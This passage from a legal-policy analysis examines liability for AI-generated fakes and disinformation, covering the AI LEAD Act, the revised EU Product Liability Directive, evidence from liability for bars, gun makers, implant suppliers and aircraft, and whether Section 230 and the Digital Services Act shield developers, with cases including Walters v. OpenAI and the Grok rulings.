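For models with open code, they suggest requiring a license that forbids the removal of safeguards. A developer that used one would have met its duty even if someone broke it. That would keep open releases lawful, but a license can't be enforced against someone nobody can identify. They expect victims of sexual fakes to bring the lawsuits and the resulting safeguards to help everyone else, including the targets of political fakes. Tracing could help both groups, but a block on uploading photographs for sexual images would do nothing about a cloned voice reading a false election date.

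### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would settle by statute much of what *Garcia* left open. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, drawing partly on a model law from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill treats every AI system as a product and defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, emotional distress and any "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The head teacher's lost salary and reputation would count as harm, and a voter tricked into staying home could argue that her behavior had been distorted.

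Section 101 of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* gives a claimant four ways to hold a developer liable. She can prove that the developer designed the model carelessly, that it gave inadequate warnings, that the model did not live up to an express promise, or that the model was in a defective condition, "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable ..." Warnings matter little in misuse cases, since someone who lies deliberately already knows what he is doing. The defective-condition claim is strict, so the developer is liable even if it took all possible care. Because this claim covers foreseeable misuse, the developer also cannot argue that impersonation was never the model's intended purpose, although it could still dispute whether the defect was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm.

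The bill does not explain what makes a model defective under the strict liability claim. A claimant who alleges careless design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, but the bill attaches that requirement only to the carelessness claim. If courts applied the same test to both claims, the two would become nearly identical, as in existing law. If courts did not, claimants would choose the strict liability claim, and developers would have little idea what design was safe enough.

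Complying with safety regulations would count in a developer's favor on the carelessness and warning claims but, unlike in *Deepfake Liability*, would not protect it from liability. Breaking them would automatically make the model defective with respect to the risks those regulations address. The strict claim has an exception for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification," but the definition excludes changes that the developer authorized or reasonably anticipated. Open-weight developers could hardly rely on this exception when other people remove their safeguards, because this happens too often to be unanticipated.

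The bill would let individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general sue. It counts business losses as harm but does not list companies among those who may sue, so an employer defrauded by a cloned voice might depend on an attorney general. An attorney general could also do little about 5,000 foreign articles, because a developer is liable only for harm to a claimant. Strict liability for reputational injury also raises the constitutional problem from *Gertz*. The bill's findings include a statement that its framework does not implicate "expressive speech," but courts would decide whether that is true.

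### The European Union's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product, a question American courts are still arguing about. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and claimants do not have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. It can also order the company to disclose evidence.

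The rules on damage are much narrower than those in the AI LEAD Act.

| Type of loss | AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Revised EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Covered | Covered |
| Psychological harm | Anguish and distress covered | Only medically recognized harm |
| Property | Covered, except the product itself | Covered, except the product itself and property used only for work |
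| Lost or corrupted data | Not named | Covered, unless used for professional purposes |
| Money lost without other injury | Covered | Not covered |
| Damage to reputation | Covered | Not covered |

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the defrauded employer cannot recover its loss under it. The head teacher could recover for diagnosed depression and for earnings she lost because of that illness, but not for the salary she lost because the school believed the clip. Voters and readers of fabricated articles would have no claim unless the falsehood made them ill or damaged their property.

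Deliberate lying creates a further difficulty. Under the directive, courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the preamble extends to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Its example is a distracted machine operator, who has little in common with a man forging evidence against a teacher. If a court did find a defect, the developer could not reduce the damages it owed by pointing to the forger's part in the harm. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This would protect a volunteer group that releases a voice model, but a company that gives away weights to promote its paid services would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

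The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered more of these losses. It dealt with fault-based claims under national law, including claims for financial loss and harm to reputation where a country allows them. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had influenced the system's output.

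In February 2025, during a campaign to cut regulation and make European companies more competitive, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement between the European Parliament and the member states. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason. Axel Voss, the German legislator steering the proposal through Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty to the benefit of large technology companies. The withdrawal means that a European head teacher who wants to recover lost salary from a developer has to prove fault and causation under her own country's rules.

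## What liability did to makers of products that others misuse

Liability for AI-made fakes is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on developers, but there is some evidence from older industries. American courts and legislatures have at various times exposed bars, gun sellers and chemical companies to lawsuits over harm their customers caused, and researchers have counted the crashes, patents and accidents that followed.

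### Bars and their drunk customers

Most American states let the victim of a drunk driver sue the bar that served the driver. These dram shop laws usually apply only if the customer was under age or obviously drunk, so they are a form of negligence liability. The driver often can't pay for the damage, while the bar may have insurance and saw him before he drove off.

Wagenaar and Holder (1991), in *Effects of Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability on Traffic Crash Injuries*, studied Texas, where plaintiffs filed major suits against servers of alcohol in January 1983 and November 1984. They counted night-time crashes that involved one vehicle and injured someone, a common stand-in for drunk driving, and used the other 47 contiguous states for comparison. Crashes fell by 6.5% after the first filing and by a further 5.3% after the second, according to the evidence table in The Community Guide's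 *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption*, a review for public-health officials. The drop came when the plaintiffs filed, probably because the publicity alarmed bar owners. The sharp early effect then faded while a lasting one slowly built up. The study covers one state and two dates, so other changes in Texas in those months could explain part of the result. The comparison is also imperfect because the Texas figures cover injuries and the other states' figures cover only fatal crashes.

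Other researchers compared states with and without dram shop laws. *Alcohol Control Policies and Motor Vehicle Fatalities* (Chaloupka, Saffer and Grossman, 1991) listed the laws among several policies that each cut total traffic deaths by about 5% to 6%. The 1993 version, which covers 48 states from 1982 to 1988, implies smaller effects. The Community Guide's reviewers calculated a 2.5% fall in deaths among late-night drivers and a 3.7% fall among drivers who had been drinking.

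In a 1994 study, Frank Sloan and co-authors found that dram shop laws, which let people hurt by a drunk customer sue the bar, were associated with 4.8% fewer traffic deaths. In another study that year, the reduction ranged from 6.7% among people aged 18 to 20 to 4.4% among those over 24. They also tested alcohol prices and jail terms, but only dram shop laws were consistently associated with fewer deaths. Their 1995 survey study found no effect on binge drinking. Stout and colleagues (2000), using the same survey, found that the laws lowered the odds of drunk driving by about 4% and left heavy drinking unchanged. If people answered honestly, the laws changed how drinkers got home more than how much they drank. Where states also let adult drinkers sue the bar over their own injuries, people were more likely to drink heavily and to drive afterwards.

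Christopher Ruhm's *Alcohol Policies and Highway Vehicle Fatalities* (1996) uses the same states and years as Chaloupka and colleagues. Ruhm found that reasonable changes to the statistical model moved the estimates a great deal, and that most alcohol policies had little or no effect in the versions he preferred. States that passed one law against drunk driving were often passing others and had active citizens' campaigns, so the effect of a campaign can be mistaken for that of a dram shop law. Young and Likens, in *Alcohol Regulation and Auto Fatalities* (2000), used two more years of data and found no significant effect from beer taxes, but usually a significant one from dram shop laws.

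Estimates of the fall in alcohol-related deaths across all ages range from 3.7% to 11.3%. The Community Guide's table lists eleven studies, but most cover the same states in the same decade, so they are far fewer than eleven independent tests. They also measure crashes and drinking, not bartenders' behavior. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, and its size is modest.

### Gun manufacturers and the cities

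A gun manufacturer is further from the harm than a bartender, because the gun passes through a distributor and a shop, and sometimes a straw buyer, who buys it for someone legally barred from owning one. In October 1998 New Orleans sued Smith & Wesson, then the largest American gun manufacturer, over the cost of gun violence to the city, and dozens of other cities also sued manufacturers. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history by a gun-control campaign, reports that Smith & Wesson faced more than 30 suits when it signed a 23-page agreement with the Clinton administration in March 2000. In return, fifteen cities agreed to drop the company from their cases.

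Smith & Wesson agreed to give its handguns a hidden second serial number and, within 24 months, an internal lock, according to the summary in HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*. It would also spend 2% of its firearms revenue on guns that only an authorized person could fire, and stop supplying dealers whose guns turned up at crime scenes disproportionately often. The U.S. Treasury Department estimated at the time that 1.2% of dealers sold 57% of the guns used in crimes. Where misuse is that concentrated, a manufacturer can prevent a lot of harm by cutting off a few dealers, without raising the price for the rest.

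Nobody found out whether the deal would have worked. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, called it "a futile act of craven self-interest" in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000). Gun owners boycotted the company, and its sales fell by nearly 40% within a year. In 2001 its British owner, which had paid more than $100 million for it in 1987, sold it for $15 million. The boycott was probably not the only cause. Federal background checks on gun buyers also fell between 1999 and 2000, but only by about 6%, which is too little to explain most of the lost sales. Glock considered signing a similar agreement but decided against it. The Bush administration then abandoned the Smith & Wesson deal.

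Gun-control advocates had doubts as well. In *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker*, the Violence Policy Center complained that Smith & Wesson already supplied trigger locks with every handgun and read its new duties narrowly.

The episode shows how badly a firm can be hurt by making a safety promise alone. Smith & Wesson's customers could immediately switch to a competitor. A voice-cloning company that alone adopted a strict consent check would also risk losing customers, though less severely, even if no lobby organized against it. A law that covers every company removes this disadvantage, at least among companies the law can reach.

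The industry's more successful response was political. By 2000 thirteen states had barred their cities from suing gun manufacturers. Congress followed in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most suits against manufacturers and dealers over the criminal use of guns and ended many that were already under way. The industry's trade association, quoted in Thinking Afield's *NSSF Rejects City of Buffalo’s Frivolous Lawsuit Against Firearm Industry Members*, maintains that the cities' suits failed because they were baseless. Andrew Cuomo, who negotiated the Smith & Wesson deal as housing secretary, gives a different but compatible account. He says that other manufacturers stopped talking to him once they expected a Bush presidency to give them immunity.

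After 2005, plaintiffs had to fit their claims into the Act's exceptions, chiefly the one for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School argued that Remington's advertising had broken Connecticut's consumer-protection law. In 2022 they settled for $73 million, which the bankrupt company's insurers paid. Everytown Law, which represents plaintiffs, reports in *Victory for Gun Safety* that a federal appeals court upheld a 2021 New York law requiring gun companies that sell into the state to take precautions against trafficking. The city of Rochester argues in Everytown Law's *Rochester First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the manufacturers could identify problem dealers from police trace records and choose not to. The Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in Mexico's suit, though under a different legal test.

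The immunity's effect on gun crime is hard to estimate because the law took effect nationwide on one day, when many states already had similar laws, leaving few clean comparisons.

The evidence on dealers is better. In 2006 New York City sent undercover buyers to gun shops in other states and sued 27 that sold to obvious straw buyers. Most settled and accepted outside monitoring. *Daniel Webster Expert Report* (Webster, 2023) cites a study by Webster and Jon Vernick, which found that guns sold by the dealers they examined then became more than 80% less likely to turn up in New York crimes. The city had picked those shops because they looked bad, so some improvement might have come anyway, and traffickers may have moved to other shops. Even so, the drop is large, and these sellers met their buyers in person.

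### Fertilizer in a bomb

In 1993 terrorists set off a van bomb, made largely from fertilizer, under the World Trade Center, killing six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the buildings, sued the fertilizer's manufacturers, arguing that they could have made it harder to turn into an explosive. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. It held that the manufacturers had no duty to guard against such an attack, that the bombers had turned the fertilizer into something else by mixing it with other chemicals, and that their crime was the legal cause of the damage.

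A voice-cloning service could rely on little of this ruling. The court thought the attack too remote to foresee because the only comparable American bombing had happened 23 years earlier with a different fertilizer, but people routinely misuse cloned voices. Carpenter also did not alter ElevenLabs' software. The ruling would be more useful to the developer of a downloadable model if a user had removed the model's safeguards before misusing it.

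Because the manufacturers won, the case put no pressure on them to change the product. Regulation was slow. In 2007 Congress ordered controls on sales of ammonium nitrate, another explosive fertilizer. The Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 but never completed them.

### The suppliers who walked away

The closest parallel to a model developer is DuPont, which made a polymer used in implants for damaged jaw joints. Vitek, a small manufacturer, made the implants, each containing about five cents' worth of the polymer. In the late 1980s surgeons noticed that the implants were breaking up inside patients. Lawsuits drove Vitek into bankruptcy in June 1990, and the patients then sued DuPont.

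Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 suits against DuPont involving 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every suit that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the material was a few thousand dollars.

DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant manufacturers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of the others required the manufacturer to promise to cover their legal losses and to prove in advance that it had the insurance to do so. Sales to implant makers brought these suppliers only about 0.005% of what they earned from other industries.

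Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. A supplier sells the same input to a risky market and to a much larger safe one. In the risky market, the share of customers who buy at price p is 1 − p, so nobody pays more than 1. Each unit sold there costs nothing to make but brings an expected legal cost of l. The supplier's profit in that market is (p − l)(1 − p), which is highest at p = (1 + l)/2. If l is 0.4, the price rises from 0.50 without liability to 0.70, and the share of customers who buy falls from 50% to 30%. Once l reaches 1, no customer will pay more than the expected legal cost, so the supplier leaves the risky market and keeps its profits in the safe one.

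To measure the damage, the study sorted American medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995 into narrow technical classes and compared the classes made up mostly of implants with the rest. It left out jaw and breast implants, where the scandals themselves might have discouraged inventors. After 1990, each implant class received about 0.56 fewer patents a year than it would otherwise have had, a drop of 36%. In a similar comparison, applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves devices, fell by roughly half. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall, even at DuPont.

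Several checks suggest that patents did not fall simply because patients and manufacturers had lost faith in implants. The number of implant operations held up, and patents fell much more for American firms than for foreign ones, which could buy from suppliers outside the reach of American lawsuits. Firms moving their research to other devices could explain at most 17% of the effect. Galasso and Luo cannot settle whether society lost on balance. They estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that does not fully count the injuries some of those devices would have caused.

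Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which lets raw-material suppliers out of a lawsuit early unless they helped design, test or produce the implant, or the material was defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting returned to its earlier position relative to other devices. This recovery fits the theory, although manufacturers had also been finding new suppliers and offering them better protection.

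DuPont's position was like that of a model developer, and Vitek's like that of a deployer, such as a small app company that rents a voice model. When the deployer goes bankrupt, the victims' lawyers look for whoever has money. Residual liability would write that result into law, and in theory it works because the supplier can charge each customer for the risk. But DuPont could not tell careful implant manufacturers from careless ones, and it earned too little from them to make finding out worthwhile. A developer that earns $200 a year from a parody app has similar reasons to close the account after one lawyer's letter. The law already favored DuPont, so a developer might close such accounts even under a negligence rule it would always satisfy, unless it could get out of a suit early.

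The Vitek case differs from AI disinformation in two important ways. Vitek's patients were harmed by a bad product, and nobody had lied to anyone. DuPont also could not see what happened to its polymer after delivery, whereas a developer that hosts its model sees every request. The 1998 Act protected companies that stayed out of the final product, and that would be harder to say of a company that generates the fake recording on its own servers.

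### Does liability slow innovation?

Product liability law is supposed to make products safer, but higher liability costs can also discourage new ones. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that among large American manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs, firms with higher costs spent more on research and introduced more new products. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. For the average firm, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%.

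The data come from a single period in the 1980s, so they show which firms had both high liability costs and high research budgets, not whether one caused the other. Innovative firms may attract more suits in the first place, and Viscusi concedes in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that cause and effect are hard to separate. He is more pessimistic there than the 1993 average suggests, arguing that courts are hardest on unfamiliar risks and that unpredictable awards give firms no clear signal about which precautions to take. Both criticisms apply to generative models.

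A later study of actual litigation, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), tracked 45 leading medical device manufacturers from 1995 to 2020. During mass lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to submit a new product to the FDA in the category at issue. Their other categories were unaffected, their patenting did not slow, and new product submissions recovered soon after the litigation ended. The devices they introduced during and after the suits were less likely to be linked to deaths and injuries. Many AI start-ups could not wait out seven years of litigation as these large firms did.

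Galasso and Luo's two findings together suggest that a company sued over its main product pauses, redesigns it and returns, while a company sued over a minor product leaves the market. ElevenLabs, whose main product is synthetic voices, would probably behave like a device manufacturer. A developer of general-purpose models, for which voice imitation is one feature among hundreds, is more like DuPont.

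Light aircraft provide the best case against manufacturer liability. By the early 1990s Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes, blaming lawsuits that could concern any aircraft they had ever built. Cessna faced a $4.5 million claim after a pilot crashed drunk, and the claim was settled for $50,000 after four years, according to *Waypoints Looking Back*, a column from the pilots' association AOPA. In 1994 Congress exempted manufacturers from most suits over small planes more than 18 years old, and both companies then returned to the market.

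Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied how pilots reacted to the 18-year limit, when an owner loses the right to sue although the plane's design has not changed. They followed 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, controlling for age, model and year, and found that losing that right cut the chance of an accident by about 11%. The published paper puts the figure at 13.6%, according to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). Pilots flew planes past the limit much less at night and retired them sooner. The drop in accidents vanished when Helland and Tabarrok tested a false passage date of 1987, which suggests that the law caused it. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 showed a drop of about 15%, but there were too few accidents to rule out chance.

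These results concern people who could be hurt by their own carelessness. Kramer never expected ElevenLabs to compensate him, so shielding the company would not have made him more careful. The finding could matter for some victims, since an employer that can recover a fraudulent transfer from a voice company has less reason to make its bookkeeper call back before paying. Because the study held the plane's design constant, it can't show whether the threat of suits had made designs safer. Congress also let people hurt on the ground keep their right to sue over an old plane, as AVweb's *GARA* explains, and the head teacher's position is closer to theirs than to the pilot's.

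### When the misuser has an alternative

In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its opioid painkiller OxyContin with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, which made it harder to snort or inject a full dose. Liability was not the main cause of the change. A Purdue company had pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about the drug, but the firm also had a strong commercial motive, because the original patent was due to expire in 2013 and a new formula could help keep out generic copies.

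The 2010 reformulation of OxyContin reduced misuse of the pill, but many users appear to have switched to heroin. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, found that states where OxyContin misuse had been more common saw larger falls in misuse after 2010 and faster rises in heroin deaths. They attribute up to 80% of the tripling in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new pill. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the reformulation prevented, so the combined total did not fall. The exact share of heroin deaths due to the reformulation is uncertain, because heroin was becoming easier to get at the time and states were closing clinics that sold prescriptions freely. The timing and the pattern across states still make a strong case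 for substitution.

A determined impersonator can likewise switch from a filtered voice service to a downloaded model, and the filter could then make him harder to catch. But most people who make fakes aren't addicted to making them. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up at the first refusal, though a foreign operation probably would not.

### Free copies and lawful speech

The bar studies apply best to a hosted service that can see a warning sign, such as a customer who uploads a senator's speech and then can't read a new sentence aloud in the same voice. A voice service that refuses an impersonator loses a subscription, much as a bartender who refuses a drunk customer loses the price of a drink. Based on the bar studies, a legislature should expect liability for such services to reduce harm modestly.

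Free copying changes the effect of withdrawal, but not the logic of the implant model, which already assumes that an extra unit costs the supplier nothing. When DuPont stopped shipping polymer, implant manufacturers ran short within a few years. When a developer takes down a model that people have already downloaded, existing copies keep working, including those held by people who misuse them. The loss falls on people who would have used the next version lawfully. Unlike Smith & Wesson, the developer also has no dealer to drop once the file has spread.

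Refusals matter more when the product is speech. The last drink a bar refuses has little value to anyone, but a parody that a voice service refuses can be valuable. Political content probably brings a general-purpose developer very little revenue and a large share of its legal risk, much as implants did for the polymer companies. A developer facing heavy liability would therefore be likely to drop political voices and faces first and keep audiobooks. Congress took eight years to bring the polymer suppliers back, and a similar delay for political content would span two presidential elections.

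The damage would also be harder to notice. Galasso and Luo could measure the loss of new implants because the government records every patent and device application, and the bar studies used police reports of crashes. No agency records the satire that a filter blocked or the fake that someone decided not to make. A state that passed a liability rule for voice models could count the lawsuits, but if fewer cloned-voice clips circulated before an election, it would struggle to tell whether the rule had reduced disinformation or satire.

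## Whether intermediary safe harbors cover content a model generates

American and European law both protect online services from much of the liability for what their users post. If that protection extends to what a model generates at a user's request, American victims would lose many of their claims under state law, and state legislatures could not restore them. Judges might then dismiss many lawsuits over voice models without considering whether the developer was careless.

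### The American rule

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message on its bulletin board. The court reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher because it screened out offensive posts, which left services that checked nothing safer from liability. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service, or anyone using it, as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider."

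Section 230 protects a social network even if it ignores a victim's complaint. The statute overrides conflicting state law but does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Appeals courts disagree about whether the intellectual property exception includes state laws on the use of a person's name or likeness. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit let a television presenter sue under such a law over a dating advertisement that used her photograph, whereas the Ninth Circuit had limited the exception to federal intellectual property law. The same question would arise under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects voices.

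A firm has no protection for content that it was responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched flatmates. The site made subscribers state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and the Ninth Circuit held that it had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory profiles. But the site was protected for what subscribers wrote in an open comments box. Under this test, a service becomes a co-creator only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

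### A lie written to order

If the head teacher sued the developer of the video model that produced the clip of her hitting a pupil, a court would first ask whether the developer provides an "interactive computer service." A hosted video generator almost certainly qualifies. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that a downloaded model may not, because the definition concerns access by multiple users to a server. They add that a developer could probably meet the definition by having the model contact a server, even just to check the time. Without such a connection, developers of downloadable models, who have the least control over misuse, could have the weakest claim to protection.

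The next question is whether her claim treats the developer as a publisher. A defamation claim does, but a claim about the product's design may not. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because it concerned Snap's own design. The head teacher's complaint that the service accepted a photograph of her from a stranger without any check also concerns the service's design. If she argued instead that the service should have blocked the finished clip, a court could see that as an objection to a publishing decision.

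If her claim treats the developer as a publisher, the case depends on who provided the clip. The man who ordered it chose the woman, the act and the photograph, while the model produced every frame.

Supporters of protection regard the model as a tool that the user steers. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, compared ChatGPT to the comments box on Roommates.com because ChatGPT responds to users' requests with material drawn from other people's writing. *Provider Liability for Generative AI Companies* (Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak, 2023) makes that comparison in a footnote, but its main text is more cautious. It suggests that AI companies can "perhaps" rely on Section 230 to the extent that the output derives entirely from what others supplied, and concedes that OpenAI is probably a publisher under defamation law.

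Opponents of immunity regard the output as the company's own words. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI can generate poetry and polemics, and that such content goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is not protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said it does not cover chatbots. None of these remarks binds a court. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to expressly exclude generative AI from Section 230, and Henderson and colleagues note that the bill's existence suggests some chance that courts would otherwise protect generative AI.

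The argument that the model is a tool is stronger for a user's deliberate lies than for the model's mistakes. If a user types that a named councillor took a bribe and asks for a news story about it, the accusation comes from the user, and the developer could argue under the *Roommates.com* test that it added only the prose. The developer can't make that argument when a chatbot invents the bribe in reply to an honest question.

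Whether a safe harbor covers an output can also depend on what the victim says is unlawful about it. Kramer wrote the whole New Hampshire script, so a claim about its voting advice would concern his content, but a claim that the recording impersonated Biden would concern the voice, which the model generated. In the head teacher case, the accusation came from the user, but the model generated the convincing footage. Developers have the weakest claim to protection when a tool turns an ordinary photograph into a nude, because the model generates the part that makes the image unlawful.

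A social network that carries the clip is much safer because it had no part in making it. Section 230 protects the network whether the law attributes the clip to the user or to the developer, and it also protects people who merely repost the clip. In another recent case, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store, although the plaintiffs had framed it as a complaint about Google's claim that the store was safe (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). The judge allowed them to revise the complaint.

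It is less clear whether safe harbors protect deployers. If a court treated the output as the developer's own words, a small app using the model could argue that another company provided the content and claim protection. That argument would fail if the app's instructions to the model had helped produce the lie, for example by telling it to imitate a real newspaper.

### Copying and composing

Henderson and colleagues argue that safe harbor coverage depends on how the system produces its text. A system built to quote existing pages word for word resembles a search engine, and courts have protected search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not liable for the automatic snippets under its search results, because their text came from the pages it had found.

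Even a quotation can become the system's own contribution if the context changes its meaning. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered by quoting a medical website's list of things not to do. The wording came entirely from the website, but the system presented the warnings as advice, which made the answer dangerous.

Systems that look up sources and then summarize them are harder to classify, since they may paraphrase accurately or add a claim that no source contains. A model that writes freely has the weakest case for protection. Users can strengthen that case by supplying more of the material themselves, for example by pasting in sample articles for it to imitate. A court would therefore have difficulty classifying the Iranian operatives' copy without their prompts, because it would need to know whether they dictated the false stories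 or only named a topic.

Training matters as well. Developers often pay contractors to write or rate the answers a model learns from. Henderson and colleagues think this makes the developer look more like a company writing its own material, while ratings from ordinary users might count as other people's information. A developer that wanted protection would then have a reason to rely on its users' ratings, which malicious users can manipulate. Much of the training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests depends on the developer's own guidance, so this distinction could penalize developers for taking care, as the 1995 ruling penalized Prodigy for moderating.

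Henderson and colleagues reject both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want courts to examine the technical design closely. This approach seems fair to both sides, but it would make the outcome hard to predict before an expensive exchange of evidence about how the model works.

### American rulings on a model's mistakes

*Walters v. OpenAI* began in 2023, when Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun news website, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT warned him that it could not open the link, but then produced a summary accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl checked the accusation and did not publish it.

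OpenAI argued that nothing counts as published until a person passes it on to someone else. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial, without relying on that argument or on Section 230. It found that, given the warnings and Riehl's own doubts, no reasonable reader in his position would have taken the summary as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

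The ruling helps developers more when a user deliberately misuses a model than in cases like Walters's. A user who asks for a lie knows it is false, so it deceives no one until he passes it on. That alone could defeat a defamation claim against the developer, and the head teacher would do better to challenge the model's design.

In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. The article mentions no ruling on Section 230.

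Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge would not rule out the claim before the parties had exchanged evidence. If Starbuck proved it, the lie would be Google's own, so the case would offer little guidance on the liability of a developer whose customer had lied.

### The European exemption

The European Union's Digital Services Act kept an earlier law's exemption for hosting services. Under Article 6, a service that stores information at a user's request is not liable for it if the service does not know the information is illegal, or removes it promptly after finding out. Unlike Section 230's protection, this exemption ends if the service ignores a well-founded complaint. The Act's preamble also excludes information that the service itself provides.

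A social network that hosts the clip of the head teacher fits easily within Article 6 and owes her no damages until it learns of the clip. The model's developer fits badly. It may store finished videos in the user's account, but the user supplied only a photograph and a sentence, and the model generated the rest. The developer of a downloadable model stores nothing for the user.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. In its judgment of May 28, a regional court in Munich held that these overviews were Google's own content, so Google could not use the DSA's exemptions for hosts or search engines (LG München I, 2026). The source the overviews cited first did not mention the publishers, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

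German courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for what they display (Vetrugno, *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, 2026). The Munich court held Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI Overviews and rejected its argument that readers could check the links themselves. The order is a temporary injunction, and Google has said it will appeal (Techdirt, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026).

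Four days later, a Berlin court decided a trademark case over AI answers that named cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. The answers stayed close to the search results below them, and the court held that Google was not itself using the trademarks, as the law firm SKW Schwarz reports. The two courts applied different laws, but their rulings fit the distinction between copying and composing.

The Munich ruling would support a claim over an article that a model wrote for a user who wanted to deceive, because the court stressed that the AI rewrites material "in its own words and according to its own structure." But the false link in Munich came from neither a source nor a user, so a developer could argue that a court should not attribute to it a falsehood that a customer dictated.

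### The Grok cases

The cases over xAI's Grok are closer to disinformation, because users asked for the images. Around December 29, 2025, Elon Musk announced a feature that let X users edit posted photographs with Grok. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the next 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

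Offlimits, a Dutch organization that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and X over sexual images that Grok generates of real people without their consent. The companies replied that their safeguards prevented such images and that, in any case, the user generates them and "uses Grok as a tool." Offlimits made a sexualized video from a photograph of a real person on the day the companies' lawyers categorically denied this was possible. On March 26, the Amsterdam District Court (2026) ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images that undress Dutch residents without their consent, and banned X from offering Grok while the violation continued.

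The court held that xAI could not avoid an order by blaming the user, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent the images. It did not decide whether xAI was itself liable for them or whether the hosting exemption applied. The exemption would not have blocked the order anyway, since Article 6(4) lets national courts order a protected service to end an infringement, as the Munich court also noted (TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*).

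Each company that disobeys owes Offlimits €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The order resembles strict liability for future violations, because a company that fails to comply owes the money however careful it has been. But the money would go to Offlimits, not to the women in the pictures, who would still have to sue for compensation.

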